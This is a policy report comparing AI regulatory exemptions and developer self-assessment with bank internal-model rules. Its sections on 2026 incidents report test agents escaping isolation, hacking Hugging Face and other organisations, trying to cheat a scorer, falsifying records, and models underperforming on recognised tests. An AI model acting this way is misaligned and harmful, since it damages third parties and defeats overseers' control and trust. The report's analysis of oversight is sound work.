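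The White House Accord on Super Intelligence creates no exemption either. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it cannot release a company from any existing law. It would work like an exemption if officials chose not to act against companies because they had signed it, or if Congress cited it to block state laws.

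### Relief under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has stricter rules, which a developer can avoid, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. Developers must test these models (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

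A developer whose model crosses this threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 52*. With its notice, the developer may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". It might show, for example, that training went badly and left the model weaker than many smaller ones. Under the article's third paragraph, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, the Commission must reject arguments that the developer has not sufficiently substantiated, and the extra duties then apply.

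The case for this exemption resembles the case for internal models, since computation is easy to count but is only a rough guide to danger. The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Its criteria include the model's capabilities, number of users and access to tools. Better information can therefore add duties, whereas banks applied to use their own models mainly to lower a requirement. The Commission could presumably use the same power to end an exemption if a model turned out to be more capable than its developer had claimed.

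However, Article 52 gives weight to a developer's self-assessment but little to its risk management, because the article is about the model. On its wording, a developer with a very capable model has no obvious claim to relief even if its safeguards are excellent, and a careless developer may have a good claim if its model is weak. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, which reproduces the Act's explanation of the procedure, ties the presumption to high-impact capabilities and not to a developer's conduct.

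Another part of the Act normally treats AI systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring, lending and policing, as "high-risk". Article 6(3) lets a provider, the company that puts the system on the market, decide that its own system falls outside this category because it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must do something limited, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a decision that a person will make. A tool that puts job applications into a standard format might qualify, but not if it also builds profiles of the applicants, because the Act always treats profiling in these fields as high-risk.

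No official has to approve the provider's classification beforehand. Under the AI Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, the provider must write down its reasons, register the system and show its assessment to national authorities if they ask. A provider that correctly classifies its system as not high-risk avoids the high-risk duties, including those on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. If an authority later concludes that the system is high-risk, it can order the provider to comply with those duties, and it can fine a provider that misclassified the system to get around the rules.

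This is a real exemption, and it relies more on self-assessment than Article 52 does. It makes sense for a simple formatting tool, since approving thousands of such tools would take up time officials need for dangerous ones. But it is also risky, because a provider saves money as soon as it calls its system low-risk, while an authority may take years to notice a mistake. Registration at least gives the authority a list of systems it can choose to inspect.

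A provider that accepts the high-risk label may still be able to check its own compliance. For most sensitive uses, the Act lets it examine its quality system and technical documents, declare that the AI system meets the requirements and put it on sale without an outside assessor. The Act calls this conformity assessment based on internal control. It does not reward good risk management, because it is the standard rule and every provider in those fields may use it.

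For biometric systems, such as face recognition, a provider can choose internal control only if it has applied official European standards or specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise it needs an independent assessor. Avoiding independent assessment therefore depends on how the provider works, but the provider cannot use a method of its own. The provider itself decides whether it has followed the standards properly, though authorities can investigate a system already on the market and order the provider to correct or withdraw it.

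No record exists yet of how companies use these high-risk provisions. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

### "Similarly safe" models

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a developer can use it to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires a developer of a systemic-risk model to write a safety framework, assess the model against it and report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The chapter also normally requires the developer to have outside evaluators test the model.

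The Code lightens these duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one whose risks were acceptable. The developer compares the two models for each kind of risk. For the new model to pass, the developer must find no new way it could foreseeably cause that harm, no more than a negligible increase in scores on relevant tests, and no known difference in design or safeguards likely to raise the risk. If the model passes, the developer need not bring in outside evaluators for that risk.

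The Code's exemption resembles the financial exemptions more than anything in the Act does, because it relies partly on the developer's own measurements and earlier risk assessment. It saves effort where a full review would probably find little, for example when a developer releases a smaller version of a model it has already examined. But a mistake in the earlier assessment carries over to every model the developer compares with the one it assessed, and the exemption removes the requirement for an outside evaluation that might have caught it.

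The 737 MAX also shows the risk of comparing a new product with an approved one, because its fatal flaw lay in a feature that Boeing had not flagged as a significant change. The Code requires the developer to look for such differences, but it cannot ensure that the developer recognises which of them matter, particularly since small changes in training can affect a model's behaviour in ways that a short set of tests may miss.

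### Defences in Texas and Colorado

Texas gives relief in court based on a developer's own risk management. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since January 2026, bans developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as encouraging suicide or unlawfully discriminating. Only the attorney general can sue under it. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it does not. A continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day.

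A company is not liable if it discovers its violation through feedback, testing, state agency guidelines or an internal review. An internal review counts only if the company "substantially complies" with a recognised framework for managing AI risk. The Act cites a guide to generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as an example.

Law firms have described this defence in different ways. Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* lists substantial compliance with the NIST framework almost as a separate way to qualify. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats compliance as a condition for a company that finds the violation through its own risk review. The statute supports the second reading, because every item on its list follows the words "discovers a violation through". A company with an exemplary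 NIST programme would have no defence under this clause if it did not discover the violation.

The other routes require no framework. A company can rely on its own testing or on feedback from any person who believes a violation has occurred, which seems broad enough to include a customer's complaint. The defence therefore gives companies more reason to test and listen to feedback than to adopt a framework. The clause also does not require a company to correct the violations it finds, although a court might be unwilling to protect a company that discovered a violation and let it continue.

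Two other protections in the Texas law do not depend on how well a company manages risk. The court must presume that a defendant used reasonable care unless the attorney general proves otherwise, and a company that receives notice of a violation has 60 days to cure it, document the cure and change its policies. The presumption probably matters little in practice, because most of the bans on private companies apply only to someone who intended the harm, and the attorney general would have to prove that intent anyway.

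Colorado's AI law of 2024 tied relief more closely to risk management than Texas's law does. It required companies to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. It also required risk-management programmes, which LawFuel describes as aligned to the NIST framework or to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A company had a defence if it discovered and cured a violation and otherwise complied with one of these frameworks or a similar one. Texas lets a company qualify for relief without complying with a framework, and perhaps without curing the violation.

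The Colorado defence has not been tested in practice. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that the state postponed the law from February to June 2026 and that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. The attorney general then confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. In May the governor signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces the original act on 1 January 2027. The defence formally remains in law until then, although the state is not enforcing it and LawFuel writes that the original act "no longer exists".

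The replacement drops both the duty of reasonable care and the defence. Companies will have to tell people when AI helps make an important decision about them, explain an unfavourable result within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review. Following these rules is no defence to a claim under another law, such as the state's ban on discrimination. Until 2030, a company normally gets 60 days to fix a violation, but the attorney general need not offer this to a company that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

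Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* argues that losing the defence matters less than it appears, because companies need it less when their obligations are clear. This is persuasive, since a promise that following a recognised framework will protect a company is more valuable when the duty is "reasonable care" than when it is something easy to check, such as sending a notice within 30 days. But the clearer rules also require less. A company can send every notice on time and still use a system it has never tested for discrimination, and people harmed by that system will have to rely on older laws.

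### Independent verification in California

California considered giving developers much stronger protection through SB 813 but dropped it before the bill became law. In March 2025 the bill's author rewrote it as a plan for private organisations, designated by the attorney general, to certify AI models. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) described the resulting protection as "civil immunity" for harm caused by a certified model. In May an amendment reduced this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had used reasonable care. The January 2026 version removed the presumption as well. The governor signed the final bill on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

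Suppose a certified model causes damage and the victim sues. Under the March version, the developer could have won by proving that the model was certified, even if the developer had been careless. Under the May version, the victim could still have won with good evidence of carelessness. Under the law that California enacted (text in CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026), the court may consider the fact that an auditor examined the system to a recognised standard, but that fact does not decide the case. A victim could presumably use the same audit to show that the developer knew about a fault and ignored it.

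That is the only legal benefit a developer gets from the new law, which does not require anyone to hire an auditor. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary framework. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must set out how auditors can qualify as independent verification organisations. The agency must consider their expertise and their independence from the companies they assess. Developers may pay these organisations market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must also publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

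An earlier draft defined an audit as a test of whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. After a late change, the final law defines it as an assessment of the company's "internal controls, processes, or systems" for complying with state law. Verification organisations must still have expertise in assessing the risks of the AI itself, but the audits the law defines are reviews of process. OSHA and the FDA had trouble showing that a good process predicted a safe site or product, so a court would be right to treat such an audit as limited evidence about a particular model.

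AB 1405, a companion law signed at the same time, regulates the auditors. From 2029, only auditors on a state register may carry out these audits. They may not assess their own work, and anyone who held a relevant job at the developer in the previous 12 months cannot take part. Auditors must report whether the developer followed its own safety standards and disclose any gaps in their evidence or access. The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, after giving notice and a chance to respond.

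These rules address part of the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own auditor, but an auditor who hopes to join the company later still has a reason to please it. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. The enacted text only forbids them to seek or accept one during the audit. CalMatters' text of the law contains no regulatory relief for audited developers.

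### The rules side by side

None of these laws does what the SEC did in 2004, when it offered a lower requirement to firms whose risk management satisfied officials. Article 52 is the only provision under which an official rules on the developer's claim to relief, and that claim is about the model rather than the developer's risk management. Under the other exemptions, a developer can usually act on its own judgement and wait to see whether anyone challenges it. Later checks deter a company only if it expects to be caught and has enough to lose, as the earlier example of weak firms imitating strong ones showed.

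The table describes the rules as they stood in early October 2026.

| Rule | What the developer asserts | Who checks | Relief | How relief ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52(2) | Its model poses no systemic risk despite the computation used | The Commission, when the developer submits its case | No extra duties for systemic-risk models | The Commission designates the model |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | Its system poses no significant risk | The provider, then perhaps a national authority | No high-risk duties | The authority reclassifies the system and may fine the provider |
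| EU AI Act, internal control for biometric systems | It has applied official standards and meets the requirements | The provider, then perhaps a national authority | No independent assessor | The authority orders correction or withdrawal |
| EU Code of Practice | Its model is no riskier than an accepted earlier one | The developer, with oversight by the AI Office | Lighter duties, including no outside evaluation for that risk | The comparison no longer holds |
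| Texas HB 149 | It discovered its own violation in a listed way | A court, if the attorney general sues | No liability | The court rejects the defence |
| Colorado's 2024 law, not enforced | It cured a violation and follows a recognised framework | A court, if the attorney general sues | A defence to liability | The replacement law takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 813 | An auditor examined it to a recognised standard | The auditor, then a court | The audit counts as evidence but does not decide the case | The court gives the audit little weight |
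| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | It has a safety framework and follows it | The state, usually after a report or incident | None | Not applicable |
| Illinois SB 315 | It meets its duties under the law | An independent auditor from 2028 | None | Not applicable |
| White House accord | It has adequate internal controls | An external auditor and a board committee | None | Not applicable |

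## What does the record show about AI developers' own risk management?

Most of these AI rules rely on developers' own judgement, so the rules' value depends heavily on how good that judgement is. The public record is short. Companies began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, and the best-documented failures and the most expensive precautions both date from 2026.

### What safety frameworks contain

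METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework. According to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

Most frameworks set thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model much more dangerous. The most common ones concern help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. OpenAI uses two levels. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It reaches "Critical" if it brings a new kind of danger. OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one, even if it doesn't plan to release the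 Critical model.

A company runs evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. These tests have to draw out everything the model can do, because a weak test can make a model look safer than it is. Seven of the twelve companies commit to testing this way. Once a model reaches a threshold, the company tightens its protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. It also restricts what users can get the model to do.

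All twelve frameworks cover safeguards for released models, some form of oversight and a way to update the policy. METR found that nine set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the company's analysis of how each danger could arise. The company itself decides whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and it can later change the thresholds and the standard for safeguards.

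The promises also differ in how easily an outsider could check them. xAI relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, although it says only that it "may utilize" them. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds, arguing that they leave room for judgement while the science is still developing. METR's comparison covers only what the companies wrote, so it does not show whether they complied.

### The promise to pause

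The most demanding promise in the early frameworks was to stop if safeguards fell short. Anthropic dropped its version of that promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that a panel of outside reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated commitments to pause. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". All four companies are among the eight where METR had found conditions for halting development.

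A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops while its rivals carry on, the most advanced models will come from less careful companies. But developers are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so a promise that lapses then is weakest when the public most needs protection. The Federal Reserve Board had a similar worry about waiving penalties under precommitment.

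### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It ran the models as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, in an environment that it meant to keep isolated. The agents reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. They gained control of part of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

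OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that lists several earlier warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission | The leaders of incident response still did not know about the message board in early July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
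| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system | It took the system offline, added restrictions and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | It learned that Hugging Face had announced a breach | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised another alert | It stopped the tests, connected its agents to the breach on 20 July and told the public on 21 July |

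OpenAI's alarms worked on several occasions, but its staff underestimated how serious the warnings were. In June, responders knew that agents were communicating and moving around the network, and let the test continue. In July, they closed one route and restarted testing within two days, and the agents found another route the next day. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of the early signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warnings.

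Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and notified law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI acted quickly once it linked its models to the breach, telling Hugging Face that day and the public a day later. But its own staff had first seen agents using the internet without permission eight weeks earlier.

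Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices checking part of this account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they seemed to be looking for information about how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

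These findings have limits. The investigators had too much material to read themselves and relied on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also found that the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records. METR took no fee, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in had influenced some drafting and editing decisions. Auditors whom a firm pays face similar pressure.

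METR did not examine the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent another attack, so the account of missed warnings in May comes from OpenAI. What it reports is credible, since a company has little reason to invent embarrassing failures, but it may leave out others. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

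OpenAI's more reassuring claims need more caution, because METR did not set out to confirm them. OpenAI reports that in a test it created after the attack, the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. It also reports that its automatic review system would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. If these claims are right, the public was safer from OpenAI's products than the attack suggests. METR has since called for investigations that would trace such dangerous behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

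### Breaches at other developers

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the misconfigured tests back to April, so the first breach may have happened more than three months before the announcement. Anthropic found the breaches by reviewing 141,000 test runs and did not name the organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

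More details emerged in October, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that four models had reached real systems outside their test environments, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One gained administrator access to another party's system, changed its settings and viewed an individual's personal data. The newspaper describes these incidents as previously undisclosed, but at least some are probably the breaches that Anthropic announced in July.

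Anthropic blamed a testing partner for leaving internet access on when the instructions required it to be off. In August, after Meta's Muse model hacked another company, Meta similarly said that Irregular, a security start-up running the test, had misconfigured it. Even if both explanations are right, a single mistake by a contractor should not be enough to let a model attack a stranger's computers. A developer that monitors a session of ten hours or more also has plenty of time to notice the problem.

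Google took longer to disclose its case. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies in May, and that Google revealed this on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had asked about it.

In all these cases, the harm came from a safety test. Developers have good reason to measure dangerous abilities before releasing a model, and their frameworks generally commit them to doing so. But a model that can hack well enough to need such a test may also be able to escape from it, so containment is part of the developer's risk management.

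### Candour and poor control

The number of incidents a developer publishes depends on how many occur, how many it notices and how many it chooses to reveal. Suppose one developer has 10 serious incidents in a year, notices eight and publishes all eight. Another has 40, notices 10 and publishes two. Ranking them by published incidents would make the second developer look safer, even though it had four times as many incidents.

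Anthropic's July announcement shows some candour, because it came from a search of old records, and without that search Anthropic would have had nothing to announce. OpenAI's first disclosure is weaker evidence of candour, because Hugging Face had already made the breach public and its own investigation had found traces of OpenAI's systems, so the truth would probably have come out anyway. But OpenAI's August report also described the warnings in May and June, which Hugging Face had no obvious way of discovering. Google's disclosure is the weakest evidence, because a newspaper was already asking questions.

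Anthropic's models hacked three organisations that had no part in its tests, and the company's openness afterwards does not excuse those breaches. Published incidents are good evidence that a particular control failed, but they do not reliably show which developer has the worst controls.

*OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour. Such a total grows as people search harder, and it mixes trivial cases with serious ones. Outsiders can also struggle to establish which company is responsible. Transluce, a research group, reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. The tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce would not confidently attribute the attempts to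 OpenAI.

In a fairer comparison, the same outside team would examine a random sample of runs from every developer, using one definition of an incident. The team could then estimate how often incidents happen at each company and how many the company had missed or withheld.

### Training pauses and a shelved model

Developers have also stopped work even though this put them at some disadvantage. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down the family of models behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and two days later it halted all training of the main model. It later paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused some reinforcement learning too.

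In September another internal OpenAI model got past security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models, and said that this put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The incident happened only weeks after OpenAI published its plan to prevent a repeat of the July attack, so its fixes were incomplete. But it responded much more firmly than in June, when staff let a suspicious test continue.

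OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of a working control, because the company acted before releasing the model. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped a release planned for October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. KTVU adds that OpenAI researchers had raised concerns. The decision shows that OpenAI has let a bad test result stop a valuable product at least once. Without the test results for models that OpenAI did release, outsiders can't tell whether it applies the same standard every time.

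Anthropic disclosed in its filing that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a further delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the first stage of training for the company's next model would start in January instead of November, or later if safety work had not progressed enough. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it in research to make later models more capable.

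The delay was partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued, which would make up some of the lost time. But Anthropic was also reassigning staff, which is harder to fake than a new policy document. It had already moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

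The commercial effect of such caution is uncertain. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that pauses could delay revenue and let competitors get ahead, and Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the delay. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors did not obviously react badly to the delay.

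Anthropic made this choice nine months after dropping its promise to pause, so a developer may stop without a binding commitment, but it may also decide not to. Amodei himself argued that voluntary measures were insufficient and called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations.

### Grades from public evidence

The reviewers who criticised the weakened promises were working for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long campaigned for slower AI development. Its AI Safety Index grades companies on their published policies and other evidence. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies and concluded that their practices fell short of their public commitments (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*).

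Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six areas for the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using public information and whatever the companies supplied. Anthropic came first with a C+. It scored 2.66 on a scale where a B is worth 3, ahead of OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The index's grades for safety frameworks alone, based on four indicators, ranged from B- to F.

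The grades are easier to compare than the companies' own claims because they use the same criteria for every company. But the grades depend on the reviewers' judgement about what good practice looks like, and on how much each company reveals. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the institute's survey. The last three received an F overall, perhaps partly because they did not respond. Mistral objected that the criteria did not suit a company whose models anyone can download and modify.

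The timing of the July edition exposed a more serious limit. The institute published it on 7 July, the day before OpenAI's agents began the activity that led to the Hugging Face attack. The edition ranked OpenAI second, and the public did not know about the warnings that OpenAI's staff had seen in May and June.

### A check from inside Anthropic

METR got much closer to a developer's private evidence when it spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster research could produce dangerous abilities before the company has safeguards ready, so Anthropic's policy includes an early-warning threshold for such acceleration.

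Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as significant but still below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version, read by METR, which called it "plausible" that the speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Anthropic had grounds for its public wording, since its central estimate was just below two and it thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but the public version left out how close the judgment was.

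In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside reviewer METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, questioning a judgement by the company that could have triggered further action.

Measures of how much AI speeds up a developer's work can differ widely, so a developer that can choose between them has a lot of freedom in deciding when it has crossed a threshold. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In informal polls and interviews, employees using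 Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. The two figures are compatible, because a person can finish individual tasks much faster without the whole company advancing at the same rate.

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. He argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the details would have exposed commercial secrets and shown other developers how to go faster. This concern is legitimate, and a regulator could address it by reading the full evidence in confidence.

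## How far does the experience of finance carry over to AI?

Many banks' own models understated risk even though conditions for checking them were fairly good. Banks had years of data on losses, they could express each risk as a sum of money, and their capital absorbed some of the mistakes. AI developers are worse placed on all three counts, and their products change faster. However, a regulator would have only a handful of AI developers to watch, and a developer can often switch off a model faster than a bank can raise capital.

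### Too few catastrophes to test a claim

A bank's losses should exceed an accurate 99% value-at-risk estimate on about 2.5 of 250 trading days, so a very bad model can usually be detected within a year.

Suppose instead that an AI developer estimates its chance of causing a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year. If the estimate is right, the chance of five years without a catastrophe is 0.999^5, or 99.5%. If the true figure is 1 in 50, twenty times higher, the chance is still 0.98^5, or about 90%.

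| True yearly chance of a catastrophe | Chance of none in 5 years | Chance of none in 20 years | Chance of none in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.5% | 98.0% | 90.5% |
| 1 in 50 | 90.4% | 66.8% | 13.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 59.0% | 12.2% | 0.003% |

Five clean years are therefore very weak evidence. Someone who first thought yearly risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50 were equally likely should be only 52% confident in the lower figure after those five years.

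To support the developer's claim at 95% confidence, the clean record must be long enough that it would have at most a 5% chance of occurring if the risk were 1 in 1,000 or higher. Solving 0.999^*n* = 0.05 gives about 3,000 firm-years. The twelve companies that had published safety frameworks by December 2025 would need 250 years to build up that record. In 12 or 13 years, they could build up the roughly 150 firm-years needed to rule out a risk of 1 in 50. Both figures assume that the risk stays constant and that the companies' failures are independent, and neither assumption is likely to hold.

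Finance has the same difficulty with extremes, since no bank has enough history to check what the formula for loans assumes about a one-in-a-thousand year. But ordinary defaults are common enough to test the estimates that banks put into the formula, and Behn and colleagues used them to show that German banks' estimates were too low.

AI developers would need something similarly frequent to count, such as break-ins by their models. Suppose, for illustration, that one break-in in 100 leads to a catastrophe. A developer with a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 would then average about one break-in every ten years, and a developer with a risk of 1 in 50 would average two a year. At the higher risk, the chance of five years without a break-in is less than 1 in 20,000, so a clean record that long would be strong evidence that the risk is lower. By the same reasoning, a developer whose models broke into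 three organisations in 2026 could hardly claim a risk of 1 in 1,000. These conclusions depend on the ratio of break-ins to catastrophes, which nobody knows and which may change with each new model.

Developers can also test their models, but a test result is a weaker guide than a default record. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results informative about anything beyond the settings of the test. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites research showing that advanced models can underperform on tests they recognise. Lending has no equivalent, since whether a company repays its loan doesn't depend on whether a supervisor is counting defaults. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) adds that some of the most important AI risks involve an adversary,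 and a model that has withstood past attackers may not withstand the next one.

### No common unit and no capital

Banks' risks can all be measured in money lost, so a supervisor can add them up and compare one bank with another. But AI developers each define their own danger levels. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, gives the example of Meta, whose framework at the time required safeguards only if a model had every ability needed for a particular attack, while OpenAI or Anthropic might act if a model had only some of them. One company could therefore hold back a model while another released a similar one.

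Ayobami wants officials to define each level by a list of things a model can do, such as the work of an entry-level AI researcher. That would make developers easier to compare, but the levels would still only rank models. A level 4 model would not necessarily be twice as dangerous as a level 2 model, so a regulator could not add up the levels of a developer's models to get its total risk.

Mehta proposes a number instead, which he calls Effective Compute-at-Risk:

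score = computation used in training × autonomy × reach.

Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, measured against the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. A model trained with 10^26 operations, with an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.4, would score 2 × 10^25. If the developer persuaded officials that the autonomy was only 0.25, the score would halve, but the model would be just as dangerous. Banks did much the same when they reported low default estimates. Agreeing on a unit would not solve the problem, since banks that all reported in percentages still disagreed about the same borrowers.

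A bank's capital can also cover the loss when its model is wrong, as JPMorgan's did in 2012. An AI developer could compensate a company that its model had hacked, but money can't undo a large loss of life. Mehta notes that central banks can lend freely in a financial crisis, but nobody has a comparable tool for a dangerous AI system that has spread.

Insurance would not fill the gap either. According to *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), America's private nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner, and the government provides further cover. A developer that expected a catastrophe to bankrupt it would also have little reason to worry about the damages it would owe.

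The closest equivalent in AI to a bank's capital is a margin of safety, such as putting strong safeguards in place well before a model seems to need them. This margin helps if the developer has underestimated the model's capabilities, but unlike capital, it doesn't cover losses once the safeguards fail.

### Supervisors, shared failures and speed

Officials know less about AI models than the companies that build them do. Thomas points out that much of what a regulator would need to know is secret or exists only as employees' know-how, and that government pay makes it hard to hire people who understand it. A proposed US law would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, test advanced models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observes that the centre could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its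 deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on the centre's staff.

Bank supervisors had more experience than AI regulators would have, and they still missed a great deal. AIG's supervisor did not know how much the company might owe on its swaps. But AI regulators would have far fewer firms to watch. Thomas expects perhaps a dozen companies to need supervision, while the body that oversees American broker-dealers has more than 3,000 members. A small team of specialists could know every important AI developer well.

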